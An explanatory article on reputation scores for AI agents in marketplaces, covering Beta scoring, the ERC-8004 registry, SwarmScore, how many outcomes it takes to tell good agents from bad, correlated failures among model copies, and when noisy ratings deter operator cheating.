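# Reputation scores for AI agents built from noisy interaction outcomes

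## What an agent reputation score is and how it is computed

A reputation system combines reports of how a person or program behaved in past dealings into a score that strangers can look up before dealing with them. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run one, for human buyers and sellers. Developers are now building them for AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, sell or carry out tasks for someone else. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

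Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a long contract translated by evening. Three unknown agents offer the service at the same price. One has 20 past jobs on record, 18 of them successful. Another has two, both successful. The third has no record. The purchasing agent may be unable to judge the translation even after delivery, so it has to choose based on the records alone.

### From an interaction to a decision

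Every record starts with an interaction, here a translation job, whose outcome is success or failure. The client may then submit a rating, which is a report about the outcome. A formula turns the ratings under one identity into a reputation score. The identity is the account, key or registry number to which the record belongs. Some systems skip ratings and compute the score directly from outcomes. The next client uses the score to decide whether to hire the agent, how closely to check its work, or whether to exclude it.

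Error can enter at each step, beginning with the outcome. A careful translator sometimes fails because the source text is illegible, and a careless one often succeeds anyway. Checking the work adds more noise. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *AgentReputation*, a proposed design for markets in software work, that expert reviewers disagree and automated tools raise false alarms.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as testimony, which need not match what happened. A client may be lenient or take a bribe. Many clients never report anything, and *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) says negative feedback is especially hard to obtain.

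The formula can also combine results from tasks that need different skills. Chishti and colleagues imagine an agent with 500 debugging jobs and a 92% success rate, and a newer agent with 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. A single score is likely to favour the first agent for a security audit of software that controls $10 million, although skill at debugging is poor evidence of skill at auditing.

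Whoever uses the scores must choose a threshold for flagging an agent as bad. Suppose a market has 100 good agents and 10 bad ones, and the score flags 13 agents, 8 of them correctly. The false positive rate, the share of good agents that are flagged, is 5%. The detection rate, the share of bad agents that are flagged, is 80%. Precision, the share of flagged agents that are bad, is 8 out of 13, or 62%. The decision also affects later evidence, because an agent that nobody hires produces no new outcomes that could correct a mistaken score.

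### Sorting and deterrence

A reputation score is used for sorting, which means finding out which agents are good, and for deterrence, which means giving agents a reason to behave well because future clients will see today's failures. In a survey of reputation systems, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) put the choice of partners first and describe the incentive for good behaviour as a natural side effect.

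A reputation score can sort agents even if none of them ever reacts to it, because clients can use it to avoid, for example, a translation agent that stays defective. It can also deter bad conduct when all agents are equally able, provided that whoever controls an agent's conduct cares about its future business. For an AI agent, that will often be the operator, who picks the model and writes the instructions.

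Jøsang and Ismail describe a case in which ratings failed both to identify dishonest sellers and to deter fraud. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, and the sale collapsed only because the buyer became suspicious just before paying. Two of the men looked trustworthy because they had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The risk of losing a good reputation may not deter sellers from using it to commit one large fraud, because that fraud could be worth more than all the honest business the reputation would bring.

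### The Beta reputation score

The Beta reputation score of Jøsang and Ismail is the standard statistical answer to the purchasing agent's problem. It assumes each agent has a fixed but unknown probability of success and estimates that probability from the agent's record.

The calculation starts from a prior, a belief held before any evidence. Here the prior treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians write this as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities, with two parameters α = 1 and β = 1. Each success then adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. After r successes and s failures, α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, and the score is the mean of the curve:

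score = α / (α + β) = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The translator with 18 successes and 2 failures gets a Beta score of 19/22, or 0.86, against a plain average of 0.90. The newcomer with two successes gets 3/4, or 0.75, against a plain average of 1.00. The Beta score therefore ranks the experienced translator above the newcomer, reversing the order given by the plain average. The translator without a record gets 0.50, whereas a plain average would require dividing by zero.

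The formula treats every agent as if it had started with one success and one failure. This prior pulls the score towards 0.5, an effect called shrinkage, which weakens as evidence accumulates. For the experienced translator, the record has 20/22 of the weight and the prior has 2/22.

Ratings can be split or weighted. A half-satisfied client can add 0.5 to both the positive and negative counts, and a marketplace can give large transactions more weight so that an agent can't earn a high score through a run of trivial sales. Jøsang and Ismail also weight ratings by the rater's reputation. A favourable rating from someone with no record adds nothing, while one from a rater with three positive ratings and no negative ones counts half.

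Old ratings become less informative when an agent changes, so the system can include a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of all earlier ratings by a fixed proportion each time a new one arrives. If that proportion is 10%, the total weight never exceeds that of ten new ratings. The score also depends on the order of the ratings. The experienced translator scores 0.88 if its two failures were its earliest jobs and 0.73 if they were its latest.

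Forgetting discards good evidence about an agent that never changes, but it helps deter cheating. Without forgetting, the score of an agent that cheats one client after 200 successes falls from 0.995 to 0.990, which hardly anyone would notice. With the 10% rule, it falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

Chard and colleagues adapted this method for Cairn, a service on which agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Evidence in Cairn loses half its weight every three days, whether or not new ratings arrive. Cairn also shrinks the score a second time. It computes a confidence c = n / (n + 3), where n is the weight of the remaining evidence, and reports c times the Beta mean plus (1 − c) times 0.5. The table applies both methods to the three translators, assuming all ratings are new and have full weight.

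| Record | Plain average | Beta score | Cairn score | Cairn score after three days without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 successes, 2 failures | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 2 successes, 0 failures | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| No record | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Cairn publishes the confidence next to the score so that a client can tell a mediocre agent from an unknown one. An agent with ten successes and ten failures scores 0.50, the same as the unknown translator, but with a confidence of 0.87 instead of zero.

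### Good agents, bad agents and the outcome gap

In the simplest model, a market has two kinds of agent, good and bad, that differ only in how often they succeed. The outcome gap is the success rate of good agents minus that of bad agents, and it measures how well a single outcome distinguishes the two kinds.

Suppose that good agents succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 60%, a gap of 0.35. A good agent is then about 61 times as likely as a bad one to produce a record of 18 successes and 2 failures. If bad agents instead succeed 90% of the time, the gap is 0.05, and the same formula shows that a bad agent is about 1.5 times as likely as a good one to produce that record.

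Gaps are likely to be small where misconduct is rare or hidden. A translation agent that works as well as its rivals but leaks one document in twenty has an outcome gap of at most about 0.05. If clients never discover the leaks, the gap in what they can report is zero.

Dishonest parties can also attack the record itself. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. With the Beta prior, an agent with 2 successes and 6 failures scores 0.30, and a new identity raises its score to 0.50. Sybil identities are identities that one party controls but presents as independent. If the same agent keeps its original record and uses Sybil identities to add 20 favourable ratings with full weight, its score rises from 0.30 to 0.77. Rating inflation means that ratings rise, or cluster at the top of the scale, without a matching rise in quality, for instance because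 clients find it awkward to complain.

Jøsang and Ismail assume that no participant can change identity, rather than trying to solve the identity problem. They also assume that the pieces of feedback their framework combines are independent.

### What differs from human sellers

Both assumptions are harder to defend for AI agents. A human seller can open a second account, but that takes some effort, and the seller has limited time to run it. Software can create identities in bulk. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a single blockchain transaction that registered 182 agents.

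Another difference is that agents can be copies of one another. A hundred agents with separate names and records may run the same model with the same instructions. A flaw in that model then affects all hundred, so a client who hires three of them as a safeguard may get the same mistake three times. Evidence about one copy is also evidence about the others, but scoring each identity separately ignores this evidence.

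An agent's operator can also swap its model, rewrite its prompt or connect different tools overnight, while its identity and score stay the same. Singh (2026) writes in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, that "last month's feedback describes last month's agent." Human sellers change too, but seldom as completely or as quickly.

The Beta method estimates an agent's success rate, which can be stable even when its outputs vary. A translator, for example, can have a stable success rate without ever repeating a sentence. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that ratings of AI agents make little sense because the same agent never produces the same output twice, but a score doesn't require identical outputs. Problems arise when the success rate itself changes.

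### ERC-8004

The most prominent attempt to give agents a public record is *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first version in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find and choose one another without already having a reason to trust each other. The standard went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, and ASPERN, a commercial tracker, counted about 2.36 million registrations at the start of December.

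The design has three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. The owner can sell the token, and Singh warns that the accumulated reputation goes with it. One agent can also hold several identities for innocent reasons. The post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent on three blockchains with a separate score on each, and no proof on any of them that the scores belong to the same agent.

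The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each made up of a number, which may be negative, and up to two free-form tags, such as "uptime", for what the number measures. In the early versions, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. According to Xiong and colleagues, the current contract lets anyone except an agent's owner and operators rate it. Raters can optionally attach proof of payment, for example through x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for online services within a web request.

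The registry keeps no official score. A client who wants one chooses which raters to count, and the contract returns the plain mean of their ratings. Two clients can therefore get different scores for the same agent. For the three translators, the contract's mean would rank the newcomer with two jobs first. The design leaves better formulas and the defence against fake raters to outside services. A 2025 text of the standard on Ethereum's website included a warning that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents.

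The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as a validator's verdict after rerunning the task. These checks would make the record reflect outcomes more closely. However, according to Singh, the developers withdrew the registry for rework, and it was not part of the official deployment as of September 2026. In practice, the standard therefore offers ratings rather than independent checks.

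### SwarmScore

A score can also be built from outcomes. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes one in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is dated March 2026, expires in September 2026 and is only a work in progress.

SwarmScore runs from 0 to 1,000 and covers the last 90 days. Up to 400 points come from browser tasks that a verification system has confirmed, and up to 600 from sales whose payment settled without a dispute or refund. For each part, the formula multiplies the success rate by a volume factor, which grows with the number of jobs and reaches its maximum at 100 browser tasks or 50 sales. The experienced translator, with 18 good sales out of 20 and no browser tasks, gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 600 = 216 points.

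Stone intends the volume factor to keep luck from inflating a score, but it also means that failures don't lower a seller's score before the fiftieth sale. Until the factor reaches its maximum at that point, the number of jobs cancels out of the calculation, and each settled sale adds 12 points. A seller with 40 good sales out of 40 gets 480 points, and so does a seller with 40 out of 50.

The marketplace uses a seller's SwarmScore to set how much of their payment it holds back until delivery. It holds back the entire payment at 0 points, 44% at 700 points, and never less than 25%. New identities start at 0, the bottom of the scale, so whitewashing cannot raise a SwarmScore as it can raise a Beta score. This rule also makes honest newcomers wait until delivery for all of their money.

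Computing a score from outcomes still requires knowing who controls each account. Stone's list of known attacks includes sellers trading with buyer accounts they control, accumulating low-value transactions, or picking only easy tasks. The draft also states that the score does not measure honesty or safety behaviour.

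## How many outcomes it takes to tell good agents from bad

A client or overseer can wait until an agent has a set number of outcomes, then flag it if its success rate falls below a cut-off. The number needed depends mainly on the gap between the success rates of good and bad agents. If good agents succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 80%, a test that wrongly flags 5% of good agents and misses 5% of bad ones needs about 46 outcomes per agent. If bad agents succeed 94% of the time, the same accuracy requires about 5,600.

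Those numbers apply to an agent that never changes and outcomes that are correct and independent of one another. Real records rarely meet these conditions, so they usually provide less evidence about an agent than the number of outcomes suggests.

### A fixed number of outcomes

Let p_G be the success rate of good agents and p_B that of bad ones. Over n jobs, a good agent's observed success rate varies around p_G with a standard deviation of σ_G/√n, where σ_G = √(p_G(1 − p_G)). The same formula with p_B gives the standard deviation for a bad agent. For large n, the observed rates follow a bell curve, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre.

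To flag only 5% of good agents, the cut-off has to sit 1.645 × σ_G/√n below p_G. To miss only 5% of bad agents, it has to sit 1.645 × σ_B/√n above p_B. The smallest sufficient n is the one at which these two distances add up to the gap:

1.645 × (σ_G + σ_B) / √n = p_G − p_B

n = 1.645² × (σ_G + σ_B)² / (p_G − p_B)²

Telling an agent with a 95% success rate from one with an 80% rate takes n = 46 outcomes (σ_G = 0.218, σ_B = 0.400, gap = 0.15). Telling 95% from 93% takes about 1,500, and 95% from 94% about 5,600. An agent that does ten jobs a day would need about five days, five months and a year and a half respectively.

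Halving the gap in success rates roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed, because the gap is squared in the denominator. The increase from 1,500 to 5,600 is slightly less than fourfold because outcomes vary a little less at a 94% success rate than at 93%.

The bell curve is only an approximation when failures are few. By an exact calculation, a client needs 50 jobs to distinguish an agent with a 95% success rate from one with an 80% success rate. The client flags any agent that fails six or more of them. This rule flags 3.8% of good agents and misses 4.8% of bad ones.

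A different scoring formula can't improve on these numbers. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, explained in QuantEcon's lecture *Likelihood Ratio Processes*, no test has a higher detection rate at a given false positive rate than one based on the likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is the probability of the agent's record if the agent is bad, divided by its probability if the agent is good. When the only evidence is a fixed number of outcomes, each a success or a failure, the ratio depends only on how many were successes. A cut-off on the Beta score is therefore the same test, since the score rises with every additional success.

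### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A fixed sample wastes outcomes when the answer is obvious early. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy made this complaint during the Second World War about tests that compared two projectile designs over, for example, 1,000 paired firings. He thought a seasoned officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better. Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

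Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, let the number of observations depend on the results. Applied to an agent, his test starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after every job. With success rates of 95% and 80%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. If α is the false positive rate and β the share of bad agents missed, the client stops at one of two limits:

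flag the agent when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

clear the agent when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With 5% error rates, the limits on the ratio are 19 and 1/19. If an agent's first three interactions fail, the ratio reaches 64, which is above the upper limit, so the client flags the agent. If the first 18 succeed, the ratio falls below 1/19 and the client clears the agent. An agent with two early failures followed by 18 successes has a ratio of 0.73, so the client keeps watching because the ratio is still between the limits.

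| Success rates | Fixed sample | Sequential test, average for a good agent | Sequential test, average for a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 46 | 28 | 19 |
| 95% and 93% | 1,500 | 780 | 700 |
| 95% and 94% | 5,600 | 2,830 | 2,670 |

The averages come from Wald's approximation, which ignores how far the last outcome pushes the ratio past the limit. The true averages are somewhat higher in the 80% case, where a single failure changes the ratio a lot. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the agent is good or bad. The best possible stopping rule therefore saves about half the outcomes, but the number needed still follows the inverse-square law.

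The sequential test also lets the client check the record after every job, which the fixed-sample rule does not. Under the fixed-sample rule, the client flags an agent whose success rate after 50 jobs is 88% or lower. If the client applied that cut-off after every job, one failure in the first eight would be enough to flag an agent, and 34% of good agents have at least one. Anyone who acts as soon as a live score falls below a fixed cut-off is making the same mistake.

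Lower error rates require more observations. In one QuantEcon simulation with two fairly similar distributions, Wald's limits led to a decision after 11.1 observations on average, with error rates of 3.3% and 7.0%. Looser limits cut the average to 2.2 observations but raised the error rates to 14.6% and 41.0%.

Suppose a test is designed to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 93% one, and an agent's true rate is 94%. The test then takes about 1,200 outcomes on average, with no upper limit, and is almost equally likely to clear or flag the agent. An overseer must also keep watching after clearing an agent, because the agent may change. Restarting the test after every clearance adds another 5% risk of a false alarm each round. In the 80% case, a good agent would be wrongly flagged after roughly 560 jobs on average.

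### How fast the errors shrink

The fixed-sample formula gives the number of outcomes needed to reach a chosen error rate, and the Chernoff exponent describes how fast the error falls as the record grows.

QuantEcon derives it for a test that picks whichever explanation makes the record more probable. For any particular record, the test goes wrong when the less probable explanation is the true one. If good and bad agents are equally common, the overall error is therefore half the sum, over all possible records, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers x and y is never larger than x^φ × y^(1−φ), for any φ between 0 and 1. For independent outcomes this bound splits into one identical factor per outcome, so after n outcomes:

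average error ≤ ½ × e^(−Cn)

C = −ln of the smallest value, over φ, of p_G^φ × p_B^(1−φ) + (1 − p_G)^φ × (1 − p_B)^(1−φ)

Chernoff proved in 1952 that C is also the exact exponential rate at which the probability of error falls in the long run. For agents that succeed 95% and 80% of the time, C is 0.029, so once the record is long, cutting the error probability to a tenth takes about 80 more outcomes. For 95% against 93%, C is 0.00089 and the same cut takes about 2,600 more outcomes. For 95% against 94%, C is 0.00024 and it takes about 9,600.

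The exponent also yields the inverse-square law without anyone having to choose an error rate. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) gives it as δ²/8 for bell-shaped data, where δ is the gap measured in standard deviations. For successes and failures that becomes approximately:

C ≈ (p_G − p_B)² / (8 × p × (1 − p))

where p lies between the two success rates. The simple bound is loose for short records. At 1,500 outcomes for 95% against 93% it allows an error of 13%, although the real figure is 5%. A refined formula in the same work, with an extra factor that shrinks as 1/√n, gives about 6%.

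Lowering the error rates thus takes few extra outcomes compared with detecting a smaller gap. An overseer who wants to cut both error rates a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, needs about four times as many outcomes. Detecting a gap half as large takes almost as many, with both error rates still at 5%.

### Success rates and gaps in real agents

Telling good agents from bad is often harder than it is at success rates near 95%. Agents that succeed about half the time produce the noisiest records, because the variance of each outcome, p(1 − p), is largest when the success rate p is 50%.

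Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise for software agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran open-weight models in several configurations, ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The highest success rate was about 64%. Near that rate, it takes about 6,300 outcomes to distinguish two agents whose success rates differ by two percentage points, four times as many as near 95%.

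The best and worst runs of the same agent configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs of the same model produced identical text for the first 93 tokens, or word fragments, and then diverged. One run searched a particular file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

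Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical noise levels, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine full runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs needed, following the inverse-square law. With 500 tasks in a run, 36 runs amount to 18,000 attempts per agent, far more than most marketplace agents are likely to have on record.

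Newer models can have very similar success rates. On *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 42.5% of tasks and Kimi 2.6 on 41.3%. If those were the success rates of good and bad agents, telling them apart with a 5% error rate would take about 16,600 outcomes. The benchmark uses a language model as judge, and when that judge scored the same finished work three times, the success rates varied by up to 1.9 points. Noise from an AI judge can therefore be as large as the difference between the agents being rated.

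The gap between two agents can be larger, even when they run the same model. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) and 34.9% with another. About 30 outcomes would be enough to tell these two agents apart.

### Outcomes that repeat each other

The sample-size formula treats each outcome as fresh evidence, but outcomes often share a cause. If each pair among m outcomes has correlation r, the variance of their average is larger than for independent outcomes by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

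design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The m outcomes then give only as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent outcomes. This equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, however large m is.

Repeated attempts at the same task are one source of correlation between outcomes. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, had three models attempt an expense task three times each. One model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A second scored 0.10 every time, so its later runs added almost no information after the first.

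*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts. This correlation can serve as r in the design effect. For Devstral-2 with its better scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues' figures imply a value of roughly 0.74, so five attempts at the same task give about as much information as 1.3 independent outcomes. A client who sends an agent the same kind of invoice a hundred times may therefore learn much less about its work in general than they would from a hundred independent outcomes.

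Copies of one model also tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between forecasting agents' errors on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.68 for agents running the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

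Using different models helps less than one might expect. In the same experiments, agents running different models still had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them provide only as much information as 2.2 independent agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a programming study with twelve models and 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors were independent.

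Switching providers may not help either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Its results may not carry over to other kinds of work, but they suggest shared failures won't disappear as agents improve.

These correlations come from agents that faced the same questions or problems. Copies that do different jobs for different clients should be less correlated, but even a weak correlation limits how much information a long record can provide. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.01, a record of any length provides no more information than 100 independent outcomes. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 93% one would require a correlation below 0.0007.

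The same arithmetic applies to raters. If ten client agents use the same model to judge a translation, their ten favourable ratings may provide little more evidence than one.

### Records that fade

A forgetting factor sets another ceiling. Suppose an agent receives R ratings a day and each rating loses half its weight every h days, which is its half-life. New ratings add R units of weight per day, while a total weight of W loses W × ln 2/h per day. The two balance when:

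W = R × h / ln 2

With ten ratings a day and Cairn's three-day half-life, the weight levels off at about 43, however long the agent has been working.

The score is somewhat more precise than an average of 43 outcomes because it also draws on many older ratings with small weights. A weighted average is as precise as an equally weighted average of (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) outcomes. Squared weights fade twice as fast as the weights themselves, so their sum levels off at half of W, the sum of the weights. The score is therefore as precise as an equally weighted average of 2W, or about 87, outcomes.

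That is enough to distinguish an agent at 95% from one at about 85% with 5% error rates, but far too little to distinguish it from one at 93%, even after ten years of work. Cairn would still report a confidence of 0.94 for such an agent, because its confidence figure depends only on the weight of the evidence, not on the gap the client cares about.

To reach the equivalent of 1,500 outcomes, the agent would need about 175 ratings a day, or a half-life of about 52 days at ten ratings a day. A longer half-life makes the score slower to react. With a 52-day half-life, if the agent turned bad today, ratings from its good period would still carry half the weight in its score after 52 days. A designer has to decide whether detecting small differences or sudden changes matters more, or keep two scores with different half-lives.

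### Who hires the agent, and for which jobs

An agent's reputation influences which clients hire it, and this distorts the reviews it receives. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, call this the selection effect. In their example, a low-quality product pleases only the half of customers who are fond of that kind of product. While everyone believes the product is good, everyone buys it, and half the reviews are positive. Once its reputation has collapsed, only those customers still buy it, so all its new reviews are positive.

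Rational customers can correct for this if they see every past review in order and know how tastes vary. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such customers learn the true quality exponentially fast, as long as some people keep buying regardless of the reviews. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one customer's action shifts the log-likelihood ratio towards the truth. When outcomes are independent, the same quantity determines how many outcomes Wald's test needs on average.

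Summaries are harder to correct, because a reader can't tell what earlier customers believed when they bought. Customers are guaranteed to learn from a summary only under a further condition. The range of shares of favourable reviews that a good product could receive, across all beliefs customers could hold, must not overlap with the range for a bad product. Overlap is more likely when the outcome gap is small. A client who relies only on the mean from ERC-8004's contract has only a summary, so this condition applies. Besbes and Scarsini show that customers who treat the average review as a measure of quality will generally overestimate quality.

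In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though selection biased the ratings. In the fixed-sample model, 25 outcomes give that accuracy if good sellers succeed 95% of the time and bad ones about 73%. The eBay result is encouraging for markets where sellers differ that widely, but it gives little reason to expect equally fast learning when success rates differ by two percentage points.

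Selecting agents by score can also completely stop new evidence about some of them. Chard and colleagues simulated a market with some agents that always gave wrong answers, and measured detection of these agents by F1, which combines detection rate and precision and equals 1 when both are perfect. F1 was 1.00 when clients chose agents at random. It fell to 0.07 when they hired only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and some minimum confidence, because the suspect agents got no more jobs. Sending a few low-risk jobs to doubtful agents would keep producing evidence about them.

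Differences in task difficulty cause a similar problem. Suppose good agents succeed on 98% of easy jobs and 80% of hard ones, while bad agents succeed on 90% and 30%. With five easy jobs for every hard one, good agents succeed 95% of the time overall and bad ones 80%. But a good agent that takes only hard jobs also succeeds 80% of the time, and a bad agent that takes only easy jobs succeeds 90% of the time.

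A longer record makes these errors more likely. A likelihood test compares two success rates, and when the true rate matches neither, the test ends up favoring the closer one, as QuantEcon shows with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For 95% and 80%, the dividing line is 89%. With enough outcomes, the test will almost certainly flag the good specialist and clear the bad agent that avoids hard work.

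The remedy is to record what kind of job each outcome came from and compare agents on similar jobs. Theory supports this approach, because in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, extra information about past customers' preferences never slows learning. But splitting the record by job type leaves fewer outcomes in each part, and the sample-size formula applies to each part separately.

### Pooling the records of agents that run the same model

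Combining the records of all agents that run the same model provides more outcomes. Suppose 200 operators each run one agent on the same model, and each agent does ten jobs a day, for a total of 2,000 outcomes a day. If an update by the model's developer lowered the success rate from 95% to 93%, the combined record could reveal the drop within about a day if the outcomes were independent, while a single agent's record would take five months.

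Differences between operators reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Suppose operators' success rates average 95%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Two outcomes from the same operator then have a correlation of about 0.05. If each operator contributes 20 outcomes, the design effect is about 2, so the pool of 4,000 is equivalent to about 2,000 independent outcomes. Shared failures are a bigger problem, because if every copy mishandles the same document format on the same day, the failures can look like a lasting decline.

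However, pooling hides differences between individual operators. If one of the 200 agents succeeds only 60% of the time because its operator cuts corners, the pooled success rate falls from 95.0% to 94.8%, too small a drop to notice. About 11 outcomes from that agent would be enough to distinguish it from an agent with a 95% success rate. Pooling the two Devstral-2 agents in equal parts would give a success rate of 49%, which isn't accurate for either agent.

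A compromise is to use the pooled record as the prior for each agent's own score. If operators vary as in the example, the pooled record justifies starting each agent at 0.95 with the weight of about 18 outcomes, instead of at 0.50 with the weight of two. An agent with 12 successes in 20 jobs then scores 0.77, and its own outcomes count for more as they accumulate.

The pooled prior gives honest newcomers a fairer start, but it also makes whitewashing more attractive. Under the ordinary Beta score, an agent with 12 successes in 20 jobs would drop from 0.59 to 0.50 by taking a new identity. Under the pooled prior, it would rise from 0.77 to 0.95.

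## When a noisy score deters misconduct, and when starting over pays

An operator can often choose how well an agent works. The operator of a translation agent might charge for a strong model and run a cheap one, and clients would still accept most of the translations. A reputation score deters this if the operator expects to lose more in future business than the cheating brings in. Noise weakens the deterrent because many cheated clients notice nothing wrong. The deterrent is weaker still when new identities are easy to get, because the operator can leave a bad record behind.

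### The deterrence condition

Suppose that cheating on one job brings a one-time gain, and that the agent's future business is worth less after a failure than after a success. Cheating raises the probability of failure by the outcome gap, which here means the difference between the same agent's success rates when it works honestly and when it cheats. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

gain from cheating once ≤ outcome gap × value lost after a failure

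An operator who cares less about later income multiplies the right-hand side by a discount factor, a number below 1.

Suppose cheating gains the agent 1, with no discounting. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time when honest and 80% when cheating, the gap is 0.15, and a failure has to reduce its future earnings by about 6.7 to deter cheating. With a gap of 0.01, the reduction has to be 100. Clients impose this loss by hiring the agent less or paying it less, and they can do so without finding out whether it cheated.

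Honest agents therefore incur the penalty too. An honest agent that fails 5% of the time through bad luck loses, on average, 0.05 × 6.7 = 0.33 per job in the first case and 5 in the second. In the second case, where the gap is smaller, honest work is worth doing only if a job earns at least five times the extra amount the agent would gain by cheating on it.

*Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) also works out what happens when raters make mistakes. If they misreport 5% of outcomes, the gap between ratings is only 90% of the outcome gap, and an honest agent gets a negative rating on 9.5% of jobs instead of 5%. At a gap of 0.15, this roughly doubles the loss from bad luck.

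| Outcome gap | Loss needed after a failure | Honest agent's loss per job | Honest agent's loss per job if 5% of ratings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.0 | 10.6 |

Missing ratings do less damage, provided the system counts them as positive. If half of all dissatisfied clients stay silent, the penalty for each negative rating has to double, but honest agents receive half as many of them, so their average loss stays the same. Dellarocas shows that counting missing ratings as negative is less efficient when some satisfied clients stay silent. The "no news is good news" rule depends on clients being genuine, because an operator could hire its own agent and collect positive ratings by leaving none.

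### Longer records don't deter better

*Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (Dellarocas, 2005) showed that bad luck limits how well any such system can deter cheating. In the model, a seller auctions one item per period, takes the payment and only then decides whether to make a costly effort. Everyone knows the seller's costs and abilities, so buyers don't need ratings to learn what type of seller they face. In the 2003 version, which contains the proofs, buyers see roughly how many of the seller's last N ratings were negative.

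In the best equilibrium, a seller with no negative ratings always makes the effort. A seller with some negative ratings makes it less often. Buyers expect this and bid less, and the lower bids are the penalty that keeps sellers with clean records honest. Since honest sellers also get negative ratings now and then, they earn less than they would if they could bind themselves to honesty in advance. The shortfall per period is:

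cost of effort × failure rate when honest / outcome gap

A cheating seller saves the cost of effort, so the loss is the same as in the table, 0.33 or 5 when effort costs 1.

No system that publishes all or part of a seller's past ratings can reduce the shortfall. Dellarocas proved that showing only the latest rating works as well as showing the entire history. Deterrence depends on how much the next outcome will change the seller's prospects, and older ratings contain no information about the effort it is making now. With a gap of 0.15 and a patient seller, a system that shows one rating takes 6.7 from the seller in the period after a failure. A system that shows 30 ratings takes about 0.22 per period for 30 periods on average, which is the same total.

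A marketplace may therefore want one score for sorting agents and another for deterring misconduct. Sorting agents with success rates of 95% and 80% takes about 46 outcomes per agent, but deterring an agent that could switch between those rates takes only one recent outcome and a large enough penalty.

The penalty has to come out of the seller's margin, though, and a small gap requires a very large margin. For a patient seller, the equilibrium exists if buyers value a guaranteed success at more than 1/gap² times the cost of effort, which is about 44 times the cost at a gap of 0.15 and 10,000 times at 0.01. If honest sellers fail 5% of the time, no published history can sustain any effort when buyers value a guaranteed success at less than about 9 times the cost at the larger gap, or 600 times at the smaller one. The gap is squared because a small gap both weakens the deterrent and means that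 effort hardly improves what the buyer gets. The second effect disappears if the misconduct causes harm that ratings rarely pick up, such as a leaked document. Clients might then pay a lot for honesty, but ratings would still be a poor way to enforce it.

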